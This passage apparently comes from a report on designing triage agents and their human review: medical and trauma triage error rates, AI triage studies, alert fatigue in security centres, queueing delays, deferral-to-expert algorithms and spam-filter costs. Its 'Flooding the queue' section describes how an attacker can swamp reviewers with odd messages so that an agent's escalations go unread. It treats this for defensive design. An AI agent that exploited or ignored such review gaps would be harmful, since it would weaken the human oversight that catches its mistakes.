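The same arithmetic can make a mailbox agent look better than it is. Suppose it files away 10,000 emails, 50 of which matter, and escalates another ten that matter. Only 0.5% of the filed emails are misses, but the agent has missed 50 of the 60 important ones. Anyone assessing such an agent should ask what share of the important emails it missed.

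Few trauma systems come close to the College's targets. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that includes all of a region's hospitals keeps under-triage within the recommended limits without excessive over-triage.

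Improvements can also fade. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* found that new criteria came with an immediate 15.2% drop in under-triage, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year. Five years at that rate would undo more than two thirds of the drop.

### Five million emergency visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of ESI errors. It compared the level nurses assigned with the care patients later received in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. The study counted level 3 patients as under-triaged if they later needed treatment for a critical illness, and level 2 or 3 patients as over-triaged if they needed fewer than two kinds of resources.

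By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, almost nine false alarms for every miss. Sax and colleagues classed about a third of the misses and a quarter of the false alarms as meaningful errors. Most patients were at level 3, so many of the false alarms were probably people placed in the middle of the queue, not rushed to a doctor, who turned out to need only one test.

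The 3.3% has the same weakness as the Swedish 4.8%. Among patients who needed critical treatment, nurses placed only 65.9% at level 1 or 2, so they missed about a third of the people for whom triage matters most. They did better with patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour. Of these, 60.9% counted as under-triaged, but most of those were at level 2, and only 14.1% were at level 3 or below.

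Some of the misses look avoidable. A common reason that level 3 patients should have been at level 2 was that they later needed concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a diabetes drug that lowers blood sugar, and the hospital's records listed those prescriptions. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such facts for the triage nurse, much as Elastic's security agents receive staff records with each alert.

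Under-triage rates also varied threefold between hospitals that used the same index. Even with a written policy of escalating doubtful cases, much evidently depends on the people who apply it.

### How AI triage performs

Much of the evidence from real patients concerns software that doesn't learn from data. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four studies in which real primary-care patients had used AI triage tools, and all four tested fixed rules or decision trees. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

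The low and high figures for under-triage measure different things. The study that reported 2% counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The one that reported 17.2% counted any advice less urgent than a nurse's, and still classed 97.6% of the tool's assessments as safe. When Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies, the share of safe decisions was 90.8%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 31.9% to 99.5%, so the estimate gives a clinic almost no guidance.

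There is much more data on language models. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared the ESI levels that seven models assigned from the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki with the levels that doctors had assigned. It measured agreement by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.467, and the faster version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176.

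The models generally chose more urgent levels than the doctors did. But when they predicted who would need admission to hospital, they differed in which error they made more often. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek wrongly predicted admission three to five times as often as they missed one, while the reasoning version of GPT-5 missed more admissions than it wrongly predicted. A model that appears cautious when rating urgency can therefore still underestimate the need for admission.

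The doctors' levels are an imperfect standard, since the Californian study shows how often staff misjudge urgency. The model may have been right in some of the disagreements. Nedos and colleagues also left out answers that didn't follow the required format, which made up 2.1% to 9.6% of cases depending on the model. A hospital would need a rule for such cases, and the safest is probably to send the patient to a nurse.

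The models have improved since, but new hospitals may still be a problem. Lee, Shang and colleagues (*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, 2026) tested several methods on three sets of cases: teaching examples from the ESI handbook, patients at a Korean hospital other than the one that supplied the training cases, and US patients from later years than the training data. The table shows how often each method chose the right level.

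| Method | Handbook examples | Second Korean hospital | Later US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | not tested | 45.4% | 58.6% |
| Language model with instructions only | 78.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| Language model with 40 example cases | 83.1% | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| Language model with the 40 most similar past cases | 82.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% |

Every language-model method did worse on real patients than on textbook ones. Forty general examples didn't help with real patients, but the forty most similar past cases did. Relying on similar cases is useful for ordinary patients but worrying for unfamiliar ones, because even the most similar past cases may not be very similar.

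The simple statistical model under-triaged 42.5% of patients at the second Korean hospital, compared with 23.7% of the later US patients. The Korean training set was smaller (689 patients against 10,000), which may explain part of the gap. Still, a team that moves a working triage model to another hospital should expect its misses to change.

### A tool that nurses can overrule

These tests ran on stored records, whereas Taylor and colleagues studied a decision-support tool in working emergency departments. According to Xi's (2026) summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with the tool, and patients moved through the department faster. The medical software company iatroX reports that, across 174,648 visits at three sites, identification of critical-care patients rose from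 78.8% to 83.1% and the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

For every 1,000 critical patients, that would mean 169 misses instead of 212, a reduction of a fifth. This kind of comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes in the departments, and a tool can improve recognition simply by leading nurses to rate more people as urgent. But the shorter waits suggest that any extra false alarms didn't cause a backlog at the entrance.

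*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a tool works. (Taylor is a co-author, and three of the other authors work for Danaher Diagnostics.) The tool estimates each patient's risk of three outcomes: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If either of the first two risks passes its threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it within seconds, and can choose another level. Like an agent that follows a cost threshold, the tool acts on the risk of a very bad outcome even when that outcome isn't the most likely one.

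### What an avoided miss costs

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage with AI and remote assessment. They projected that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. These figures come from exploratory scenario modelling rather than counts from real departments, and they depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set the threshold.

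If the two low figures belong together, and so do the two high ones, each avoided miss comes with between three and four extra false alarms. In the least favourable pairing, 12 avoided misses and 120 extra false alarms, there are ten for each avoided miss. AI-assisted triage would then be worthwhile if missing a critical illness did more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems very likely when the illness can kill within hours. Whether it is worthwhile is less obvious if each false alarm takes the last free bed.

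The review's evidence for the models themselves is about how well they rank patients. In four studies of adults, their pooled AUROC was 0.874, so they usually scored a critical patient above a non-critical one. But a hospital also has to choose a threshold, and Ashour and El-Banna caution that a good AUROC doesn't show that a model beats ordinary triage at that threshold.

### Why accuracy can mislead

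Comparing any triage score with that of a rule that involves no judgement is a useful test. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short case descriptions for *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. In 25 of them, the patient needed immediate emergency care. The other patients needed an ordinary appointment or observation at home. Always recommending the emergency department would be right in 50% of cases and miss no emergencies, but it would also send the other 25 patients there unnecessarily.

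Six models answered each case three times and were right 89.11% of the time overall. Four of them recognised every emergency in every run and sent at most 4% of the other cases to the emergency department, so they clearly beat the simple rule. Like the decision models in Bontrup's study, they were better at spotting emergencies than at sorting the other cases.

The comparison is closer for Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 80.67% of the time. It missed five of the 75 emergency presentations and never sent anyone to the emergency department needlessly. The simple rule would have missed none but caused 75 needless trips. Although that rule is right only half the time, it does less harm overall if missing an emergency is more than 15 times as harmful as a needless trip.

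The rule looks much worse when emergencies are rare. In the Californian departments, about 1.3% of visits led to intensive care. Escalating everyone would produce about 76 false alarms for each of those patients, while escalating nobody would be correct for 98.7% of visits but miss every patient who needed intensive care. Escalating everyone also leaves the queue in order of arrival, so the sickest patients are seen no sooner. A useful report on a triage agent therefore lists the agent's misses and false alarms separately, along with how common important items were.

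### Patients who fit no pattern

Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that triage software can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off". Part of the concern is that articulate patients may go ahead of sicker ones if software ranks people by how well they describe their symptoms in terms it recognises.

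Most of the studies don't report error rates for such patients. None of the four studies in the primary-care review broke down triage errors by age, sex, ethnicity or any other social characteristic, though two had collected enough data to do so. The Greek hospital kept no record of ethnicity. Cai and colleagues included cases with misleading or reassuring details, but reported results only by disease and by model. Their results on those cases could therefore be much weaker than their 89.11% average.

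The clearest warning comes from a stress test that they cite, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 960 structured cases. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies in the test. In borderline cases, its advice mostly became less urgent when relatives or friends played down the symptoms. The Greek results suggest a similar weakness. The model that was best at choosing a clinic did well on eye, ear and throat complaints, but was poor at recognising who belonged in the resuscitation room or the area for minor cases, and sent many of those patients to internal medicine.

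The Californian study offers an indirect measure of unfamiliarity. Most of its patients belonged to the health plan that ran the hospitals, so staff could see their medical histories. Non-members had a 15% higher risk of under-triage and a 10% higher risk of over-triage than members, after adjustment for other factors. One would expect missing information to cause errors in both directions, though the two groups may also have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

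Rarity in the data doesn't explain every gap. Black patients made 800,984 of the visits, yet their risk of under-triage was 18.5% higher than that of white patients. The risk was 36.7% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care, even though their records contained a plain warning. More examples would do little to help these patients if the nurse or the software misreads the information already there.

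Language models can add errors of their own. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each patient's record, identical except for sex and race, and ran seven models on all 2,280 cases. Some models assigned different triage levels depending on the patient's sex, and the effect was stronger in some racial groups than in others. Developers can run this test before anyone uses a system, because a difference between two otherwise identical patients shows a problem even when the right triage level is unknown.

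The evidence on older patients conflicts. The ESI handbook warns that people over 65 are at greater risk of under-triage, partly because age and medication can suppress the usual signs of serious illness. The Swedish trauma study also found a higher risk from the age of 60. But in California, patients aged 80 or over had a 34% lower risk of under-triage than those under 30. The studies covered different patients and defined errors differently, so a hospital has to measure its own error rates for a group instead of relying on another hospital's figures.

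### When false alarms harm other patients

In a crowded emergency department, over-triaging one patient makes others wait longer, and Sax and colleagues cite evidence linking long waits to higher mortality and more hospital admissions. The usual case for escalation overlooks this by assuming that false alarms do little harm. A policy meant to prevent missed cases may cause one if it puts ten people with minor problems ahead of someone with a hidden infection.

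One reply is to quickly reassess the escalated patients before committing much time to them. Sax and colleagues cite earlier studies in which separating out patients with minor problems shortened stays without reducing the quality of care. Trauma centres can call a smaller team for patients who may not need the full one. In the studies that Ashour and El-Banna reviewed, assessment by video or phone was associated with a 15% to 40% shorter wait to see a clinician. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization* reports benefits from using machine-learning recommendations to direct patients to different care pathways in a working department.

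Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 20 of them critically ill, and the first sort escalates 300, including 19 of the 20. A full assessment takes 20 minutes, so assessing all 300 takes 100 hours of staff time. If a nurse first spends four minutes on each of the 300 and passes on only the most worrying 60 for full assessment, each step takes 20 hours, which saves the department 60 hours.

But the second look can also miss critical patients. If it passes on 18 of the 19 it receives, the two stages together find 18 of the original 20 critical patients, or 90%, although each stage finds about 95% of those who reach it. A patient whom the nurse sets aside should therefore still see a clinician, in an area for minor cases or after a fixed wait, and staff should be able to change the decision. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study based on observation and interviews in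 three Danish departments, found that triage there was already a dynamic process rather than a single act of classification.

A person is probably still better than a language model at taking the second look, because the models tested in Thessaloniki were weakest at telling the most urgent patients from the least urgent. With a mailbox agent, the user takes the second look by glancing at a notification, which may take only seconds.

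## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up

Escalating an item helps only if somebody has time to review it. Suppose a triage agent finds 1,000 unfamiliar items a day, 10 of which matter, and the staff can properly review 200. If the agent escalates all 1,000 and the staff review them in random order, on average they find two of the important items and miss eight. Demoting everything would miss all ten, so the cautious policy of escalating everything prevents only two misses a day and takes up all of the reviewers' time.

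Reviewing items in order of arrival doesn't help. The backlog grows by 800 items a day, so after three days it holds 2,400 items, or 12 days' work. A letter that arrives then with a ten-day deadline won't be reviewed until the deadline has passed.

The staff could also spend a fifth of the usual time on each item, which would let them review all 1,000. They would do better than before if they still recognised at least three of the ten important ones. But rushed reviewers make more mistakes, and a review by someone who is often wrong may not be worth doing.

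### How delay grows

Delays become long well before the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random times, reviews vary in length, and a single reviewer takes items in order. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the reviewer can complete in a day and λ is the number of items that arrive. With round-the-clock review and μ = 200, the formula gives these delays:

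| Items arriving per day | Share of capacity used | Average time until reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 14 minutes |
| 180 | 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 198 | 99% | 12 hours |

Delay grows this way because arrivals and review times are uneven. A reviewer who has nothing to do for an hour can't save that hour for the next busy spell, and at 99% of capacity reviewers have almost no spare time to clear the backlog after one. At 200 arrivals or more, the queue keeps growing and the average delay never levels off.

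An extra item also delays the items behind it. When arrivals rise from 180 to 181 a day, the extra item takes about 1.3 hours to get through the queue, but the combined time for all the day's items rises by almost 13 hours. An agent that counts only the reviewer's own time when deciding whether to escalate will therefore escalate too many items in a busy period.

### What security teams face

In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of the daily alerts at one security operations centre were linked to real attacks. The figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The alerts covered just over four years, and the security team had nine members.

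The centre's monitoring tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If the nine staff had divided even the lower number equally, each would have had to judge one alert every 11 seconds for eight hours. They didn't work that way, and from 2020 a router handled some alerts automatically.

At least 27% of these alerts recorded attacks that failed, and 49% were *benign triggers*, which are correct alerts with an innocent explanation, so most weren't detection errors in the ordinary sense. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. The 21 security practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most false positives to benign triggers. That study collected opinions, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured rate.

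More reviewers would not have caught every attack. The Illinois centre suffered 11 successful attacks during the period the alerts covered, and Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. The study covers one research centre with an unusually open network and leaves out alerts from individual computers, so other organisations' figures may differ considerably.

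The evidence on *alert fatigue* is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues say fatigue sets in when at least one of three measures exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of alerts that get no decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. But their survey's evidence on the fall in accuracy comes from how analysts in the Alahmadi study perceived their own decisions, and from similar accounts by practitioners. In slides about the Illinois study, Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff, 51% of whom felt their team was overwhelmed.

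Overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign, according to the survey by Ndichu and colleagues. They could therefore leave an unfamiliar attack with a low score unread, even if the software had escalated it.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A very accurate detector still produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this for a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Each event takes up ten records, so there are 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

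If the detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, there is one false alarm a day, and two thirds of the alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of the alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, because harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions. Catching more intrusions does little to raise that share. If the detector with the lower false-alarm rate caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson thought operators would learn to ignore a detector with too many false alarms even when they had time to check every alarm. He had to rely on research in power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

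In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the paper, Axelsson called the assumed probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. The Illinois data provide one. About one alert in 10,000 related to a real attack, which is worse than the one in 50 in Axelsson's bad case.

Suppose the centre added an agent that passed on 99% of the attack-related alerts and only 1% of the rest. On a day with 24,000 alerts, this would cut the number reaching analysts by 99%, to about 240. Only two or three of those would relate to an attack, and the rest would be false alarms.

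One remedy is to produce fewer alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that detection rules that aren't specific enough cause a lot of unnecessary work, and describes the objection that sorting alerts by machine learning is an "end of pipe" solution. But a rule specific to known attacks is less likely to match a new one.

### Reviewing the items that save the most

If staff can review only k items, they should choose the k with the largest expected saving. Yu and colleagues define the saving as the expected loss if the agent acts alone minus the expected cost of a review, including the reviewer's mistakes. They prove that choosing the top k minimises total cost, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before it.

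The table applies this to four emails, assuming that a review takes 3 minutes and the reviewer is always right.

| Email | Estimated chance that it matters | Average loss if missed | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible contract deadline | 2% | 2,000 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Customer's complaint | 20% | 60 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Question about an invoice | 5% | 200 minutes | 7 minutes |
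| The law firm's letter | 0.25% | 500 minutes | −1.75 minutes |

With time for two reviews, the staff should read the contract email and the complaint, which together save 46 minutes. If they ranked the emails by how likely each is to matter, they would choose the complaint and the invoice and save 16 minutes.

The letter ranks last, and the agent would not send it for review even if the staff had nothing else to do, because the estimated saving is negative. But the 0.25% estimate comes from the classifier in the two-class sketch, whose training data included nothing like the letter. If the true chance were 10%, a review would save 47 minutes and the letter would rank first. Ranking by expected saving is therefore best when the estimates are good, but it can keep unfamiliar items from reviewers indefinitely if their estimates are too low.

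Studies seldom test an alert ranking under realistic limits. Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by its top k alerts, where k is the number analysts can handle in a day, but most of the studies they reviewed report ordinary classification scores. Only two of the 26 core alert triage studies in their review used data from a working security centre.

### Letting the price of a review rise with the queue

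A fixed daily limit can waste reviewers' time on a quiet day and let a backlog build up on a busy one. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) instead raises the importance an item needs for review as the queue grows. The scale of content moderation makes it a natural test of this approach. The paper cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

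The BACID rule estimates how much harm the software's own decision about a post would do while people can see it. It sends the post for review if that harm, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. As that number grows, a post needs a higher estimated harm to be sent for review.

Lykouris and Weng also show why the most borderline posts aren't always the best ones to review. If every post of one type is close to harmless, a wrong decision about any of them matters little. Another type may be safe on average but include a few very harmful posts that a reviewer can pick out.

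*Regret* here means a policy's average extra loss compared with a benchmark that has the same limited capacity but knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. If posts stay visible for up to ℓ periods, relying only on the software or only on people can produce regret that grows in proportion to ℓ. With K types of post, BACID's regret grows no faster than √(Kℓ), so when posts stay visible 100 times as long, the limit on its regret rises tenfold.

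Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the price of a review more exactly. In their model, a language model answers each incoming question and attaches one of K confidence levels. The system then either releases the answer or sends the question to experts, who are always right but can fall behind. If h is the model's accuracy at that confidence level and b is the number of questions waiting, the best policy is to ask the experts when

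c_e × (1 − h) > M(b)

Here c_e is the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) is the cost of the review plus the future costs added by lengthening the queue. The rule is the fixed-cost threshold with M(b) in place of the fixed cost.

In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, so a review takes about three rounds and each question already in the queue adds about 0.09 to the price. Without a queue, the fixed-cost rule would ask for review whenever accuracy was below 75%. In the last round, when no more questions are coming, the formula gives these thresholds:

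| Questions already waiting | Ask the experts if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | never |

Earlier in the run, the thresholds are the same or lower, because a longer queue also delays future questions. With seven questions waiting, the system releases answers that are far more likely to be wrong than right. This minimises losses under the values assumed here, but an organisation that finds it unacceptable needs more reviewers or a safer default.

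At first h is unknown, and the system gets feedback on an answer only after an expert has reviewed it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses the lowest plausible accuracy given the completed reviews. For a confidence level with no reviews this is zero, so the system tends to send those questions to the experts. A version that used the average accuracy so far could settle on releasing answers at some confidence level and never get the reviews that would show this was a mistake.

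Regret here is the total extra loss compared with the best policy that knows every h and faces the same queue. Over T rounds, it grows roughly as √(KT) in the worst case, so running the system four times as long doubles total regret and halves regret per round. If the accuracy at every level differs by at least γ from any threshold it must be compared with, regret grows only as K log(T)/γ. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

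Tests with small Qwen models show when the learning is worthwhile. The tests measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement predicted accuracy fairly well, using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate did about as well as KL-PBD. On medical exam questions, where agreement predicted accuracy poorly, doing this produced 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning version. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts could fall behind, but none when they could review every question immediately.

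The method is of limited use for unfamiliar items because it learns about confidence levels rather than kinds of item. It would file the law firm's letter with the real newsletters, based on reviews of those newsletters at the same confidence level.

### Grouping similar items

Reviewers can cover more items if they settle many with one decision. In one attack on the Illinois centre, an intruder took over a server and used it to probe other machines. Yang and colleagues traced about 1,100 alerts to the incident, and 1,069 of them were the same alert about repeated login attempts. An analyst needs to see that alert only once, with a count.

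DeepCASE groups security events by the events that came before them, so analysts can label a whole group at a time. In the 2022 study that introduced it, van Ede and colleagues used real company data and reported that it cut analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.001% of events. The workload reduction is one of the largest reported in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, who warn that DeepCASE needs past events before it can work and that an attacker could in theory mislead it by inserting extra events.

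Unfamiliar items can also resemble each other, so a reviewer can judge similar ones together. Suppose 900 of the day's 1,000 items fall into 50 groups, perhaps because several shops have redesigned their receipts. Reviewing each group once and the other 100 items individually takes 150 reviews, which is within the limit of 200. But if an important message looks enough like the new receipts to be grouped with them, the reviewer will probably dismiss it with the rest.

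### Reserving slots for unfamiliar items

Grouping reduces the number of reviews but doesn't help an unfamiliar item that the agent has ranked too low. A designer can instead reserve some of the reviews for unfamiliar items, whatever their estimated importance.

Lykouris and Weng use a small reservation of this kind when their system doesn't yet know how harmful a type of post is. They add a separate queue for posts whose type is still uncertain enough to cause serious mistakes. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it can hold only one post at a time, so it can't use up their capacity. Lykouris and Weng show that the common approach, ranking each post by the largest potential loss the data allow, still produces too few reviews because it ignores how reviewing one post improves later decisions.

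The resulting limit on regret has an extra term, roughly Kℓ/√T, that shrinks as the system runs. Learning therefore adds less to regret over time if the same types keep coming back. Reviewing an item that is the only one of its kind doesn't help with later items, so the case for reviewing it depends on the chance that it matters.

Suppose the staff can review 200 items a day and the ranking fills every slot with familiar items. If the designer reserves 40 slots for a random sample of the 1,000 unfamiliar items, the staff find an average of 0.4 important ones a day, but they skip the 40 lowest-ranked familiar items they would otherwise have reviewed. Assuming that all misses are equally serious, the sample is worthwhile if one in 200 of the skipped items would have mattered, because the staff then miss only 0.2 a day. It is not worthwhile if one in 50 would have mattered, because they then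 miss 0.8 a day.

With a reservation this small, the staff still miss 9.6 of the 10 important unfamiliar items each day. Choosing the sample less randomly might help, since Yang and colleagues found that rare alert patterns can help separate real attacks from other alerts, although the strangest items aren't always the important ones.

### Flooding the queue

A policy of escalating anything strange lets outsiders decide how reviewers spend their day. Suppose an attacker adds 9,000 harmless but odd messages each day to the usual 1,000 unfamiliar items. Staff who review 200 of the 10,000 at random now find, on average, one important item every five days instead of two a day. The attack works even if the agent correctly identifies every message as unfamiliar.

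Raising the bar for escalation as the queue grows can make this worse, because the flood lengthens the queue and the agent then stops escalating doubtful items it would normally send for review. Saketos and colleagues' model assumes that questions come from an unchanging source, so it doesn't cover someone who fills the queue on purpose.

Reserving reviews for unfamiliar items limits the damage from a flood if the agent also treats the reserved number as a maximum. With 40 reviews reserved, the flood leaves staff finding only one important unfamiliar item every 25 days, but the other 160 reviews continue as before. The agent can also sample by sender, so that 9,000 messages from one account together have no better chance of review than a single message from another. An attacker could get around this by using thousands of accounts, and could vary the messages so that they don't form groups.

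False alarms can also help an attacker go unnoticed even when they don't fill the queue. Axelsson repeats old advice that an intruder should tackle a building's alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of alert ranking have rarely tested a system against attackers who adapt to it, so there is little evidence about which of these defences would work against them.

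### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

Because an agent's mistakes and its reviewers' workload affect each other, an organisation needs to test them as one system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for this, called READY:

1. Run the agent on representative cases and record its results, confidence and costs.
2. Choose the cheapest review policy that reaches a set level of reliability on those cases.
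3. Fix that policy and test it on cases that played no part in the choice.

The policy was tested on audits of patients' records, with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the policy either accepted the verdict or sent it to a clinician.

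Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% accuracy required clinicians to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Ranking the two by their accuracy alone would have put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, even though it needs more review.

The 76% target is low for medical work, and an average can hide a few very harmful misses. READY lets an organisation set a separate limit on the worst losses, which would suit triage better. READY assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the agent's real cases, so the measured review share may be wrong on a day when a new kind of item arrives in bulk.

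The share of cases that need review also doesn't show how long they will wait. Suppose a team can complete 200 reviews a day and must accept no more than 180 to keep the average delay to 1.2 hours. At the measured review rates, it could handle about 460 cases a day with GPT-5.4 and about 610 with Sonnet 5.

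## Quarantine: evidence from email filtering

An email system often holds a doubtful message for the user to look at later instead of escalating it. Companies have used such systems for many years, and researchers have measured how long held messages wait and how many are ever opened.

### From the inbox to refusal

The more suspicious a mail filter rates a message, the more strictly the mail system handles it. *Email*, a help page from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business last updated in February 2026, describes four outcomes.

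| Outcome | What the recipient sees | Who can recover the message | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | the message in the inbox | nobody needs to | no limit |
| Junk | the message in a separate folder, with many links and images disabled | the recipient | as long as the folder keeps it |
| Quarantined | a daily notice with the sender and subject | the recipient or an administrator | 15 days |
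| Refused | nothing | only the sender, by sending it again | no copy to recover |

Some systems also tag a doubtful message, which means leaving it in the inbox with a warning label.

A Booth user who spots a wanted message in the daily notice can click "Release" and should receive it within about an hour. However, Booth uses Microsoft's software, which by default lets only administrators release messages it classifies as malware or high-confidence phishing. An organisation can also limit users to requesting a release, which an administrator then approves or denies. The law firm's letter might therefore need decisions from two people before it expired.

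Losing a message silently is worse than bouncing it, because neither side knows it was lost, so the sender has no reason to phone instead. Booth warns that automatically forwarding mail to another account can cause silent loss. Forwarding breaks DMARC, a system in which a domain's owner tells other mail servers what to do with messages that fail an identity check, and some servers drop such messages without telling anyone.

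### How recoverability changes the threshold

Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) quantified these differences in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*. They assumed that blocking a legitimate message (a miss) is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through.

If a message has a probability p of being spam, passing it costs p on average and blocking it costs λ(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when p > λ(1 − p), which rearranges to

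p > λ/(1 + λ)

They chose three values of λ according to what happens to a blocked message.

| Treatment of a blocked message | λ | Block if the chance of spam is above |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flags it and leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 |
| The system returns it and asks the sender to send it again | 9 | 0.9 |
| The system deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |

If a filter gives the law firm's letter a 95% chance of being spam, the system should flag or return it, not delete it. The estimate is the same whichever action the system takes, but a person can recover more easily from a mistaken flag or return than from a mistaken deletion.

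The weights are judgements, not measurements. In the middle case, the weight of 9 includes the sender's extra work in resending the message to a private address and perhaps answering a riddle, such as naming the capital of France. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, note that a weight of 1 may be acceptable if the recipient doesn't care about that work.

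None of the three cases covers a quarantine that notifies the recipient. If the recipient reads every notice promptly, the right weight is probably close to 1. If nobody checks the quarantine before the message expires, the system has in effect deleted it, and the weight should be closer to 999.

The designer of a filter usually doesn't know how much harm its mistakes would do. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) lists some of the ways people had weighted that harm. The programmer Paul Graham counted the words in legitimate mail twice, and a 2003 data-mining competition allowed filters to block at most 1% of legitimate messages, without explaining why. Fawcett argues that only the user knows how harmful a mistake would be, and that the user should be able to adjust the filter to match. That would help, but one setting per user is still crude when the same mailbox receives shop newsletters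 and legal notices.

The probability can also be wrong, even for familiar kinds of mail. Fawcett cites one person's mailbox in which the share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Suppose a message contains words that are five times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. When 32% of mail is spam, that message has a 70% chance of being spam, and a filter with λ = 9 should pass it. When 90% of mail is spam, the chance rises to 98%, and the same filter should block it.

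### Filters that did worse than none

To judge a filter, Androutsopoulos and colleagues compared it with having no filter at all. Their *total cost ratio* is

TCR = (number of spam messages) / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam messages passed)

If we measure wasted time, the ratio is the time the user would spend deleting all the spam by hand, divided by the time spent deleting the spam that gets through and recovering from blocked legitimate mail. A ratio below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter.

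They tested several filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list about linguistics. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from individual words as if they were independent. The nearest-neighbour filters compare a message with the most similar old ones, and the table shows the versions that used the one or two closest levels of similarity. Outlook 2000 used a fixed list of keyword patterns. These are the best ratios for each filter:

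| Filter | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 5.41 | 3.82 | 2.86 |
| Nearest neighbour, one level | 5.35 | 2.99 | 0.12 |
| Nearest neighbour, two levels | 5.12 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| Outlook 2000 patterns | 1.84 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

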